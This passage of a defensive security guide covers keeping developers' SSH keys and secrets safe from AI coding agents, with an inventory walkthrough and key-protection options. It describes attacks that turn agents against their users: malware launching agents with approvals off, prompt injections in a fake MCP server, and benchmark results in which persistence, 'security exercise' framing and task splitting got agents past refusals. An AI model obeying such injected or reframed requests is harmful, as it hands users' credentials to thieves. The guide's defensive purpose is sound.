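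Stopping the attack when the skill runs is therefore more dependable. A sandbox that hides the .ssh directory works equally well whether the skill was malicious from the start, changed later or fetches its instructions from a web page.

### Malware that starts an agent

In the third route, malware on the developer's machine looks for an installed agent, starts it with a prompt written by the attacker, and collects the results. The malware can supply the prompt directly and choose the agent's startup settings, so the attacker doesn't need hidden text or a marketplace.

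This happened in August 2025 in an attack now known as s1ngularity. Attackers stole the publishing token for Nx, a build tool that many JavaScript teams use, through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows. On August 26 they used the token to publish altered versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

The altered packages ran a script as soon as npm installed them. The script used ordinary code to gather GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables. It then checked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started any it found with approvals turned off and a prompt to search the disk for files such as cryptocurrency wallets and keys and record their locations.

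Finally, the script uploaded the collected data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Egress control would have struggled to block this upload because developers' machines contact GitHub all day. GitHub took the repositories offline the next day, but other people had already had hours to copy the contents. In the days that followed, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Rotating those tokens promptly would have prevented this.

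The agent was the least reliable part of the operation. It contributed nothing on machines that had none of the three tools, and some models refused the request. Neither problem affected the theft of the tokens, because the script stole them without using a model.

### What an agent adds to ordinary malware

s1ngularity supports an objection that security engineers often raise: code running as the user can already read everything the user can, so it doesn't need an agent to take the keys. Troll Stealer, for one, copied the .ssh folder without any help from a model. Had the victims of s1ngularity removed every agent from their machines, they would still have lost their tokens.

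Using an agent saved the attackers from writing the file search themselves, and a search described in plain language gives antivirus software less recognisable code to detect. An agent can also adjust its search as it goes. In one AIShellJack test, Cursor searched the entire disk for AWS credentials, narrowed the search to the home directories and then listed the folder where such credentials are usually stored. But a competent malware author can program all of those steps without the risk that an agent will refuse to carry them out.

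The objection is largely right about malware. It is also partly right about ClawHavoc, where familiar kinds of infostealers did some of the collecting and skills were mainly a new way to deliver them.

An attacker who has no code on the machine can still collect files through an agent. In the CARI tests, the attacker controlled only a server's replies. The agent turned a strange suggestion in an error message into a command that read a key and sent it away. A developer working without an agent would probably have ignored the suggestion. Rules files and skills that contain only written instructions also rely on the agent to turn text into commands.

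Restricting the agent can stop an attack that depends on hidden text, but it doesn't stop a malicious package from reading the key file directly. A strong passphrase on the key makes the stolen file useless in both cases.

### A user who asks for the theft directly

In the remaining route, the attacker is the user. This makes little sense on a personal laptop, where people can read their own keys without an agent. It matters when the agent has more access than the person instructing it, as when a team shares an agent on a server, or when an intruder has got into someone's agent session but has no other way to run commands.

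*Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvCLI, a benchmark for agents under an attacker's instructions. In the benchmark, the attacker is an employee or other authenticated user who can act only by typing requests to an agent on a workstation. The test network also contains an administration server and a web server, and the machines accept SSH logins by key, without a password.

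The current version has 140 tasks. Forty give the agent a malicious goal directly, 74 also give it a technique for achieving that goal, and 26 require it to complete a full attack chain, with several stages in order. After each task, coded checks test whether the requested change has taken place. This is stricter than comparing commands and does not rely on another model's judgment.

On average, agents completed 24.46% of the direct tasks, 46.14% of the technique-level tasks and 18.68% of the full chains. Knowing a method clearly helped, since it gives the agent a plan and the separate steps of an attack often resemble ordinary administration. Individual results differed widely from these averages, as a selection of them shows.

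| Agent | Model | Technique-level tasks | Full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.16% | 57.69% |
| ReAct (a basic research agent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.35% | 3.85% |
| Cursor CLI | Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.16% | 23.08% |
| Cursor IDE | Claude Opus 4.1 | 39.19% | 26.92% |
| OpenAI Agent SDK | GPT-5.4 | 31.08% | 11.54% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.32% | 30.77% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.62% | 15.39% |

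With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the basic agent completed one chain out of 26 and OpenClaw completed 15. The gap arose partly because the model started work on only 4 of the chains in the basic agent, compared with 23 in OpenClaw. A company that tests only the model therefore can't judge how an agent built on it will respond to malicious requests.

Credential access had the highest success rate of any ATT&CK category, at 56.82%, compared with 30.00% for exfiltration. Luo and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to refuse a search for credentials because it looks like information gathering or a security audit. Sending data to an outside address is more conspicuous and gives the agent more chances to fail. This suggests that refusals protect keys less well during collection than during exfiltration.

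Refusals also weakened when the user persisted. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 70.27% of technique-level tasks when given five attempts at each, up from 24.32%. Presenting the task as a security exercise raised the rate for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 from 21.62% to 50.00%.

AdvCLI measures misuse by a user, so its results don't show how well an agent resists prompt injection. Hidden instructions in an injection conflict with what the user asked for, and the model could notice that conflict. In AdvCLI the malicious request comes from the user, so the model has to recognise that the request itself is wrong. An agent might do that well and still follow malicious instructions in a README, or it might resist those instructions but comply with a malicious user.

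### Harmless-looking requests

A model can refuse a malicious request only if it recognises the request as malicious. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests that seem harmless. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, contains 300 such requests for agents that operate a desktop through screenshots. The harm comes from something the agent encounters during the task or from the result. For example, an email might link to a phishing site, or a document that the user wants to forward might contain confidential credentials.

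Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%, while most of the other agents exceeded 90%. In the 25 tasks on data exfiltration, a category much broader than SSH keys, the rates were 92.0% for Sonnet and 44.0% for Opus. These rates are high partly because the researchers ran each task three times and counted a task as harmful if any run caused harm. Another model judged the outcome of most tasks, but its verdicts agreed closely with human experts' verdicts.

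When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Once they had started a task, they rarely reconsidered it, even if something harmful appeared on the screen. This makes refusals less reliable for protecting keys, since an agent may work for an hour before it finds a reason to open the .ssh directory.

Dividing the work among several agents increased the harm. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone. On retesting alone, Sonnet did not refuse every task again, and harm occurred in 27.9% of them. When another model broke the same tasks into small steps for Sonnet to carry out, harm occurred in 79.1%. Each step looked innocent, and Sonnet could no longer recognize their combined effect.

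The code injection tasks are the closest to a programmer's daily work. The user asked for help with a tidy project whose setup script was malicious. Neither Sonnet nor Opus read the script before running it in any of these tasks, because both relied on the project's README. Opus did inspect suspicious scripts when they arrived alone as email attachments. A developer who asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running may therefore be asking it to run code that neither of them has read, with access to every key in the developer's account.

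## Finding the secrets on a machine, and why they are there

The damage from an agent searching a developer's account depends on what it can find there, whatever prompted the search. A first scan usually finds more secrets than the owner remembers creating, because most of them are by-products of getting something else to work.

### Why readable secrets pile up

Most command-line tools ask for a login once, then save a token or key in a file and read it back for each later command, so the developer doesn't have to type a password dozens of times a day. Since the tool has to find the file again, it uses the same path on every machine, and anyone who has used the tool knows where to look. The AWS tool keeps its keys in a file called credentials in the .aws folder, and npm keeps its token in .npmrc.

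Many SSH keys have no passphrase because unattended jobs use them. A backup that runs at three in the morning has to log in with nobody there to type a passphrase, so the person who sets it up creates the key without one.

Setup guides also put secrets on a machine. Some have the reader paste a token into a command, which gets the tool working quickly, but the shell then saves the command in its history. Others have the reader paste the token into a configuration file. SecurityBrief US reports that this is common advice for servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Hush Security examined about 82,000 configuration files for coding agents on GitHub. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026), 12% of the places meant to hold a credential contained one written out in full.

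Old keys stay because removing them has no immediate benefit and might break a job that everyone has forgotten. *Compromised Credentials* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that 64% of valid secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2026. Owners often fail to replace credentials even after they become public. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories. Half of the credentials that still worked had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009. Owners have even less reason to replace an unpublished key on a laptop.

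Backups and copied home directories put these secrets in more places. Copying the whole home folder to a new laptop saves a day of setup, but it also copies .ssh, .aws and the shell history. A key that the developer later deletes may remain in a folder called "old-laptop". Agents also copy secrets into their transcripts and saved command approvals.

### How much a scan finds

The most widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian, which tested whether an agent would find planted credentials. When it launched a scanner for developers' machines in 2026, GitGuardian reported an average of 150 secrets per laptop, and thousands on some machines. In the announcement carried by Express Computer, its chief executive said that private keys made up 38% of unique secrets, and credentials for cloud, identity and secret management services another 22%.

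These numbers come from a trial of a product that GitGuardian sells, and its launch post doesn't give the number of laptops or the counting method. The average can also mislead if a few machines hold thousands of secrets. If nine laptops have 50 secrets each and a tenth has 1,050, the average is 150, although no laptop has close to that many. The share of private keys can't be read as the share of SSH keys, because web servers also use private keys and many software packages include sample keys for their tests.

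GitGuardian has also published two versions of its figure for the share of secrets found in AI directories or logs. Its chief executive said 40%, and McDaniel, who works for the company, repeats this for laptop credentials in general. The launch post instead says that around 40% of "high and critical" secrets were in AI tool directories and log files. This narrower claim is safer to cite because it is clear which secrets the company counted.

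No independent researcher appears to have repeated the count on ordinary laptops. The nearest substitute is data stolen by criminals. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages, searched the machines that installed them and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories, where researchers could examine it.

GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of these repositories. The worm's scan had listed 339,000 unique secrets, but many were false alarms. For example, it repeatedly flagged part of one of the worm's own components as login details for Box, a file storage service. After filtering the list and also searching the captured environment variables, GitGuardian counted 33,185 unique secrets, of which 3,760 still worked.

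That is fewer than two unique secrets per repository, far below 150 per laptop, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one machine could appear in several repositories and many of the machines were not laptops. The security company Wiz analyzed about 24,000 files of environment variables from the attack. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that Wiz traced only 23% of them to developer machines. The stolen data therefore neither confirms nor refutes the laptop average. It does show that a raw count can greatly exaggerate the number of working secrets. The worm's list was about ten times as long as the filtered one, and only about one in nine of the remaining secrets still worked.

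### Mini Shai-Hulud

Attackers routinely search the standard paths for credentials. A newer version of the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared in May 2026 and spreads by using a victim's publishing rights to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. On each machine, it checks a built-in list of locations. Flashpoint counted 130 file paths, including those for SSH private keys, cloud settings and the command-line versions of two password managers. VentureBeat also lists shell history and AI agents' configuration files, including their MCP tokens.

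The list has grown since then. The day after the worm appeared, copies of its source code turned up on GitHub, and Salivio (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns*, reports that several attackers can now use it. GitGuardian compared the published code with a version from August 2026:

| Operating system | Locations in the published code | Locations in the August version |
|---|---|---|
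| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The widely reported total covers several operating systems, and a laptop running one of them is exposed only to the part of the list written for it. Other analysts of the August version give different totals. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* counts more than 300 search patterns, while SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* gives roughly 200 and mentions VPN configuration among the targets. The analysts probably counted different things, since one pattern can match several files.

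Attackers have directed agents to the same files. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a separate campaign that added a fake MCP server to the settings of several coding agents. The server's tools contained prompt injections instructing the agents to read SSH keys with default filenames, AWS credentials, and .npmrc and .env files.

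Moving a key to an unusual folder would hide it from a search that checks only a fixed list of paths, but not from much else. The worm of November 2025 also ran TruffleHog, a scanner written for defenders, which recognises secrets by their content wherever they are. And the config file in .ssh would normally give the new location, so that SSH can find the key.

Anyone who suspects that this worm is on a machine should stop its background process before revoking any tokens. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* found that the May version leaves this process running, and that the process wipes the home directory if the stolen token stops working. The worm also adds itself to Claude Code's session hooks, which are commands that run automatically during a session, so removing the infected package does not remove the worm. The inventory below is for a machine with no sign of infection.

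### Making the inventory

A search for secrets should start with private keys and cover the whole home directory, including old backups, not just the .ssh folder. It should check the contents of files as well as their names, because private key files in the common text formats begin with a recognisable line whatever they are called. Some key formats are not plain text, so the search should also check for the file extensions that MITRE ATT&CK lists, such as .pem, .ppk and .p12.

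The developer then checks whether each SSH key has a passphrase. The standard program ssh-keygen can work out the public key from the private key file. If it does this without asking for a passphrase, the file has none. It can also print a key's fingerprint, a short value that identifies the key pair without revealing the private key. Two files with the same fingerprint are copies of one key, and the inventory should list them together.

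Next, the developer matches each key to the accounts that accept it. The SSH config file and shell history give clues about where to look, but only the server or code host can confirm a match. Each server account normally has an authorized_keys file listing the public keys it accepts, and code hosts list them in the account settings. Comparing fingerprints is better than trying the key on every server, which would look like an attack in the logs. A key that no account accepts can be deleted. If an account accepts a key that nobody recognises, somebody should find out whose it is before doing anything else.

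The next places to search after the keys are the shell history and configuration files. The configuration files include the saved logins of cloud and package tools, .env files, MCP settings and the shell's startup files, where people often set environment variables. The commit history of project folders also needs to be searched. Hush Security examined 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found 243 in which someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in an earlier commit.

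The agent transcripts are a separate step because, if the model is hosted, its provider has also received any secret found in them. The developer therefore needs to replace the secret even if they delete the transcript.

Finally, the developer records what each secret opens, what rights it grants, when it expires and where its copies are. This step takes the most time, but part of it can be automated. *AssetHarvester* (2024) introduces a tool that analyses source code and configuration to pair each secret with the database or service it protects. For the rest, the developer may have to ask colleagues or look up a token's permissions on the provider's website.

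The record should contain the location and type of each secret but never its value. Shai-Hulud ran TruffleHog on its victims' machines and uploaded the resulting report, including the secrets. If a defender leaves a similar report on the disk, a thief can take the secrets without having to scan for them. Some scanners, including Gitleaks, print the secrets they find unless the user turns on redaction. Replacing passwords with ordinary hashes isn't safe either, because a thief can recover them by guessing, as with the hashed names in known_hosts.

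Users should run the scan in an ordinary terminal rather than through an agent with a hosted model, because the agent would send every secret in the output to the model's provider. Redacting the output reduces the risk, but the agent might open the listed files to check the results. An agent can help write the scanner's settings beforehand, working in a folder that contains no secrets.

### What scanners detect and miss

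Scanners use four main methods, often in combination, and each misses different secrets.

| Method | Detects well | Misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known formats | Tokens with a vendor's prefix; private keys with a standard first line | Typed passwords; tokens for a company's own servers |
| Randomness | Long random strings in any format | Passwords made of words; false alarms on harmless codes |
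| Testing against the service | Tokens that still work | Logins to internal systems that the scanner can't contact |
| Known locations | Logins saved by common tools | Copies in backups and unusual folders |

Format matching is weakest on shell history. The security company Apiiro, which searched files of saved agent commands on GitHub, explains in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* that a password typed after a database command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line", which both Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly miss. Configuration files have a similar problem, as 55% of the hardcoded secrets that Hush Security found were in no vendor's recognisable format.

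Measuring randomness helps with some of these. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A random token of 40 letters and digits typically scores about 4.8 bits per character, while the password "winterberry7" scores 3.0. A commit hash, which git uses to identify a commit and which is harmless, scores about 3.7. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would miss the password and report the hash. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 would catch the password, but also many ordinary words.

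A scanner can miss nearly every secret even when most of what it reports is real. Of the nine tools discussed in *AssetHarvester*, the one with the highest precision (the share of findings that are real secrets) scored 75% but found only 3% of the secrets. In a collection with 1,000 secrets, it would find 30, miss 970 and raise 10 false alarms. The comparison is from 2024 and covers source code, so current tools may do better on a laptop. Even so, an empty report from one scanner is weak evidence that a machine holds no secrets.

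Testing each secret against the service that issued it removes most false alarms and shows which findings are urgent. But the test sends the secret to that service and may leave a login in the service's records, so a company should agree to it before anyone tests production credentials.

GitHub's check for credentials in uploaded code doesn't replace a scan of the laptop, because it never examines files that stay there. It also misses many credentials in the code that developers do upload. Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, found that the check roughly halves the leak rate for the credentials it recognises, but 51.8% of the working credentials in the study were of kinds it does not recognise. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* lists private keys among the kinds that the check misses by default.

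A developer can reasonably combine a scanner that reads file contents with one that checks the places where developer tools keep their logins. Bagel, a free program, does the second job and also reports unsafe SSH settings. GitGuardian's product does similar checks for whole companies, and GitGuardian says it scans locally and sends only metadata to its servers. The developer should then check the login commands in the shell history manually, because the scanners are weakest there.

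### An invented laptop with 40 findings

Suppose Mara's colleague Jonas scans his laptop and gets 40 findings: nine private key files, 14 entries in configuration files, eight lines of shell history, six passages in agent transcripts and three lines in a shell startup file.

Six of the 40 findings are false alarms: three sample keys from software packages, two placeholders and a commit hash. The other 34 are copies of 11 secrets, one of which has expired. Jonas ranks the remaining ten by what they give access to and how long they last.

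| Secret | Copies | What it opens | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm publishing token | 3 | Releases of a package that customers install | Never |
| AWS administrator key | 5 | The company's whole cloud account | Never |
| Work SSH key, no passphrase | 2 | Six servers and the code host | Never |
| Deployment SSH key, no passphrase | 1 | The production web server | Never |
| Production database password | 7 | Customer records, from inside the VPN | When someone changes it |
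| SSH key from 2019, no passphrase | 2 | One old server | Never |
| GitHub token | 4 | Read access to two repositories | In 20 days |
| Language model API key | 1 | Model use up to a spending cap | Never |
| Personal SSH key, strong passphrase | 1 | A server at home | Never |
| Test database password | 6 | Sample data on the laptop itself | Never |

A ranking by number of copies would have put the test password second, although it opens nothing of value. The production password drops a few places because a thief would also need to get into the company's network. *RiskHarvester* (2025) presents a tool that ranks secrets by risk in the same way, based on the value of what each secret protects and how easily an attacker can reach it.

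The order of the top two is debatable, since someone with AWS administrator access could do more damage to Jonas's own company. He puts the npm token first because a thief could use it to infect customers, as Shai-Hulud did. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) also puts publishing tokens first and recommends replacing them with short-lived logins.

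His first actions fit on a short list:

1. Have the build system request a short-lived login for each npm release, then revoke the token.
2. Replace the AWS key with a login that has fewer rights and expires within hours.
3. Replace the work SSH key and the production database password.
4. Remove the 2019 public key from the old server, which takes a few minutes.
5. Delete the home directory he copied from his last laptop, which held copies of three of these secrets.

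Because nothing suggests a theft, Jonas can set up each replacement and check that it works before he revokes the old secret. After a theft, he would revoke the old secret first and accept that something might break. He has to leave the deployment key until he can talk to the colleague who runs the nightly job, because adding a passphrase would stop the job.

The AWS key, the GitHub token and the production password have all appeared in agent transcripts, so the model provider has received them. Jonas therefore revokes the GitHub token too, without waiting for it to expire.

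A company with many laptops can shorten its list in the same way. IT Brief New Zealand reports that GitGuardian found about 2,000 secrets on one laptop at a large European telecom company and classed ten as critical. Seven of those ten still worked on production systems.

Jonas runs the scan again a week later. If the new database password is already in a transcript, he needs to find out how the agent read it before replacing it again.

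## Protecting SSH keys so that reading the file is not enough

Three of the SSH keys on Jonas's laptop had no passphrase. To protect his keys, he could encrypt the files, move the keys into hardware or switch to logins that expire within hours. These options protect against different things. An agent that can't copy a key may still be able to use it by running the ssh program while Jonas is at work.

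The table lists the options in roughly rising order of protection. It assumes an unrestricted agent that runs under the user's account.

| Option | Can the agent copy a working key? | Can it use the key while the user is logged in? | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| File without a passphrase | Yes | Yes | No obstacle |
| File with a strong passphrase | No, only the encrypted file | Not without the passphrase | Stops, unless the passphrase is stored nearby |
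| Encrypted file, with the key unlocked in ssh-agent | No | Yes | Works until the key expires or the machine restarts |
| Hardware key that requires a touch | No | Only if someone touches the device | Stops |
| Short-lived certificate | Yes, but the copy soon stops working | Yes, until the certificate expires | Needs its own way to obtain certificates |

Hardware keys are better than certificates at preventing theft, but certificates also limit the damage if a key is stolen. A company can combine the two by issuing certificates for hardware keys.

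### How OpenSSH encrypts a key file

When a user sets a passphrase, OpenSSH generates a random value called a salt and stores it in the key file. It derives an encryption key from the passphrase and salt using bcrypt_pbkdf, a deliberately slow function that repeats its work for a set number of rounds. OpenSSH then uses that key to encrypt the private key with AES-256.

According to OpenSSH's description of the format, the salt, the number of rounds and the public key are not encrypted. A copied file therefore shows which key pair it belongs to, and code hosts publish their users' public keys. In *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) collected about 17 million distinct public keys from GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad in January 2025. Someone who copies Mara's encrypted key could look up its public half in such a collection and learn her user name,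 but they still couldn't log in.

An attacker who copies an encrypted SSH key has to guess its passphrase to use it. They can do this on their own computer by running each guess through the key derivation function and checking whether the result decrypts the key. The guesses never reach a server, so no server can lock the account after failed attempts. The only protections are the slowness of the function and the strength of the passphrase.

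OpenSSH's older key format lacked the slow function and instead hashed the passphrase with MD5, which computers can calculate extremely fast. Openwall (2011), which makes the password-guessing program John the Ripper, measured 580,000 guesses a second on a machine with two processors. In 2013, flak's *new openssh key format and bcrypt pbkdf* put the speed at billions a second with a few graphics cards.

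Latacora's *The default OpenSSH key encryption is worse than plaintext* (2018) argued that this weak encryption could do more harm than none. People have to remember the passphrase, so they often reuse a password, perhaps the one for their laptop. A thief who guesses it can confirm the guess against the public key, and then has a password as well as an SSH key. The slow function OpenSSH now uses to turn the passphrase into an encryption key makes guessing much harder, but a reused password is still a bad choice.

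The first line of a key file includes the key type, such as RSA, in the old format and OPENSSH in the current one. Changing the passphrase with a recent version of ssh-keygen also converts the file to the current format. The change doesn't affect older copies of the file, such as one in a home directory copied from a previous laptop. If an agent has already read a key without a passphrase, it is too late to add one and the user needs a new key.

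### How long guessing takes

Suppose a passphrase is equally likely to be any of 2^H possibilities, where H is its randomness in bits. On average, an attacker finds it after trying half of them. At r guesses a second, the expected time in seconds is:

T = 2^(H−1) / r

The password-guessing program hashcat has supported OpenSSH keys since version 7.0.0, but the release announcement, *hashcat v7.0.0* (atom, 2025), doesn't give a guessing speed. The nearest published figure is for ordinary bcrypt, the password hash on which bcrypt_pbkdf is based. In *NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0*, forum user slyexe (2025) measured 212,600 bcrypt guesses a second on one graphics card.

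Guessing a key file's passphrase takes longer. OpenBSD's source file *sshkey.c* sets the default at 24 rounds, although OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* manual page still gives 16. Each round takes at least as much work as one bcrypt calculation in the benchmark, so dividing the benchmark rate by 24 gives about 8,900 guesses a second. The true rate is probably lower.

| Passphrase | H | Old format, 1 billion guesses a second | Current format, 8,900 guesses a second |
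|---|---|---|---|
| One of the million most common passwords | 20 | Under a millisecond | 1 minute |
| Four random words from a list of 7,776 | 51.7 | 21 days | 6,500 years |
| Six random words from the same list | 77.5 | Over 3 million years | Nearly 400 billion years |

The times in the last column assume one graphics card. An attacker with a thousand cards would need about six and a half years to guess the four-word passphrase, which is uncomfortably short for a key that never expires. A six-word passphrase leaves plenty of margin for faster hardware.

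The words in the passphrase must be chosen at random, for example with dice. A sentence is much weaker than its length suggests, because OpenBSD estimates that English prose has only one or two bits of entropy per character. A 20-character sentence therefore has 20 to 40 bits, and one graphics card would need between a minute and two years to guess it.

Users can also raise the number of rounds, but lengthening the passphrase adds more protection. Another random word multiplies the attacker's work by 7,776 and takes a second to type, while doubling the rounds only doubles the attacker's work and also doubles the owner's wait. At 1,000 rounds, the laptop in flak's test took 30 seconds to unlock a key.

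None of these figures apply if the passphrase is readable elsewhere on the machine. This is the usual problem with a nightly job. Its script needs the passphrase, so somebody stores it in a file, which an agent can read as easily as the key.

### Why ssh-agent prevents copying but not use

After the user types the passphrase once, ssh-agent keeps the unlocked key in memory. When Mara logs in to build01, the ssh program on her laptop first sets up an encrypted connection with its own session identifier. It then prepares a message containing that identifier, her user name on the server and her public key, and passes it to ssh-agent through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. ssh-agent signs the message with the private key and returns the signature, which build01 checks against the public key.

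The signature is valid only for that connection. The private key never leaves ssh-agent, which accepts requests to add keys, delete them, list their public halves and produce signatures, but not to export a private key.

However, any process that can reach the socket can request a signature, and the socket's permissions normally give access to every process with Mara's user ID. Programs inherit the socket's location in an environment variable, so if an AI agent runs ssh or git, the command finds the socket and logs in without asking for a passphrase. The most dependable fix is a sandbox that hides the socket from the AI agent.

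Bäumer and colleagues tested 13 programs that do ssh-agent's job, including OpenSSH's own, and found that none checked what it was signing. The caller doesn't have to be logging in, because the request used for logins can produce a signature on any data.

Anyone who gets a command line on the server, even once, can usually add their own public key to the list of keys the account accepts. They can then log back in without Mara's laptop, and replacing her key won't keep them out.

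A flaw in PuTTY, a popular SSH program for Windows, shows that signatures can sometimes give away the key as well. Certain signatures are computed using a secret, random-looking number called a nonce. For keys on the P-521 elliptic curve, PuTTY 0.80 derived the nonce from a 512-bit value, although the curve calls for 521 bits, so the top nine bits were always zero.

Each signature thus revealed about nine bits of information about a 521-bit private key, so 58 signatures revealed about 522 bits, roughly the length of the key. With 58 signatures, Bäumer and colleagues recovered the key in more than half of their trials. With 60, they recovered it every time, and no trial took longer than 67 seconds. A program with access to PuTTY's equivalent of ssh-agent could request that many signatures quickly. Version 0.81 fixed the flaw, but signatures made by older versions can still expose the key,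 so anyone who used such a key with those versions should replace it.

### Confirmation prompts, time limits and destination limits

ssh-agent can show a window asking the user to confirm each use of a key. Miller, in *SSH agent restriction*, a 2022 account by an OpenSSH developer, warned that attackers can get around this fairly easily by making their request when the user is expecting to log in somewhere. The window he described didn't show which server the login was for.

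Coding agents make it easy for an attacker to trigger a key request when the user already expects one. Suppose Mara asks her agent to push a change to the code host, and a malicious README has told it to log in to build01 too. She sees a request to use her key just when she expects one. If she sees two, she may well assume that git needed two connections.

With a time limit, ssh-agent removes the key after a set period, such as an hour. This protects the key overnight or during a long lunch, but not while the user and the AI agent are working together. Miller noted that people seldom used either option.

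Destination limits are more useful against an AI agent that follows the wrong instructions. Since OpenSSH 8.9, a user can add a key to ssh-agent with a list of the servers and user names it may be used for. During login, the ssh program gives ssh-agent the server's host key, which identifies the server, and the server's signature on the session identifier. ssh-agent verifies the signature, compares the host key with the list and refuses to sign for any server that isn't on it.

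If Mara limits her key to the "deploy" account on build01, her AI agent can't use the key through ssh-agent to log in to the code host, but it can still log in to build01 as "deploy". She also needs a strong passphrase on the key file, because otherwise the AI agent can bypass ssh-agent and use the file directly.

The limits have some practical drawbacks:

- They work only for logins. ssh-agent refuses to sign anything else with a restricted key, so a developer who signs git commits needs another key for that.
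- The servers' host keys must already be in known_hosts when the user adds the key to ssh-agent.
- According to the mailing-list thread *Please help test recent changes*, a wildcard covers only the matching hosts whose keys are available at that moment. A server set up next week wouldn't be included.
- When ssh-agent refuses a request, the reason appears only in debug logs, which are off by default.

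Miller called the feature experimental when he introduced it. OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent* still documents it.

### The danger of forwarding

A user can also forward ssh-agent to a remote server, which lets programs there use the keys on the laptop. Developers do this to reach one server through another or to use git on a remote machine. Anyone who controls the remote server can also use the keys for as long as the connection lasts.

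Some people run a coding agent on a separate development server to keep it away from the keys on their laptop. If they connect to that server with SSH agent forwarding on, the coding agent can still use those keys. They may not have turned forwarding on themselves. Of the 24 SSH programs that Bäumer and colleagues tested, AbsoluteTelnet and Tectia SSH enabled it by default. AbsoluteTelnet's maker told the researchers it intended to change this.

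OpenSSH has a safer way to reach one server through another, called ProxyJump. It runs the second connection through the first as an encrypted tunnel, so the laptop does all the signing and the server in the middle never has access to ssh-agent. However, the server in the middle must allow port forwarding, which many administrators disable because people can also use it to take data out of the network.

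Users who can't avoid forwarding should at least set destination limits. The final server must then support a newer form of login, or ssh-agent will refuse the forwarded request. The limits also can't ensure that the key is used only from the intended intermediate server. An attacker on that server can forward the ssh-agent connection to other machines, although the key can still only be used to log in to the listed destinations. Miller therefore recommended treating each permitted server as one to which the user has delegated the key.

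### Hardware keys that require a touch

OpenSSH can create keys that depend on a FIDO authenticator, a small device that usually plugs into a USB port. The private key file then contains only a key handle. To produce each signature, the device combines this handle with a secret that it stores and nobody can export. An agent that copies the file cannot use it without the device.

The device normally waits for a touch before signing, so a login that an agent starts at night will fail because nobody is there to touch it. During the day, the agent can start a login when the user expects to touch the device anyway. Miller considered a touch only slightly better than a confirmation window against this tactic. A PIN helps if someone steals the device, but a user who believes the login is their own will enter the PIN too.

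OpenBSD also describes resident keys, which store the handle on the device itself. They are convenient for people who use several computers, but a thief who takes the device has both parts, so the PIN matters more.

For unattended jobs, where nobody can touch the device, users can create a key that doesn't require a touch. Servers refuse such a key unless someone has explicitly allowed it. The key still can't be copied, but an agent can use it whenever the device is connected, much as it could with ssh-agent.

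Few developers seem to use hardware keys for SSH. Bäumer and colleagues found that on GitHub and GitLab, hardware keys made up less than 1% of Ed25519 keys, now OpenSSH's default type, and about 3.5% of keys on the P-256 curve. They identified hardware keys by algorithm name, so their count would miss keys in smart cards or a laptop's security chip if those keys use the ordinary names.

Touching a hardware key for every git operation becomes tiring when an agent pushes code 30 times a day. A developer might give the agent a separate key with limited permissions for git and keep the hardware key for servers.

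### Certificates that expire

At a company that uses SSH certificates, users log in to a central service, usually with a second factor. The service creates a certificate by signing the user's public key together with a list of account names and a start and end time. Servers trust the service's key, called the certification authority key, so nobody has to copy each user's public key to each server.

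A certificate does not encrypt or hide the user's private key. If an agent copies the key and an eight-hour certificate on Monday afternoon, an attacker can use both that afternoon but not on Tuesday. The short lifetime helps a lot against someone who collects thousands of keys and sorts through them later, but little against malware that logs in within minutes.

Administrators must set each certificate's end time, because OpenBSD's default validity runs from 1970 to "the distant future". They must also remove users' old public keys from the servers, or the private keys will still work on their own after the certificates expire. If the program that fetches certificates reuses a saved login, an agent can run it and get a new certificate without the user's help.

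Unattended jobs can't log in with a second factor. They need a certificate issued on other evidence, such as the identity of the machine they run on, and that identity then needs protection too. The certificate authority's key needs even more protection, because whoever holds it can issue certificates for any account that trusts the authority. OpenSSH can keep that key in a hardware device.

### Limits on the server

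Jonas's work key opened six servers and the code host. If he had a separate key for each purpose, a thief who got one could reach only what that key opened, and Jonas could replace it without changing the others. Separate keys don't help much if they are all stored unencrypted in the same .ssh directory, because an agent that copies one can copy the rest. Their main advantage is that the server can restrict each key to its purpose.

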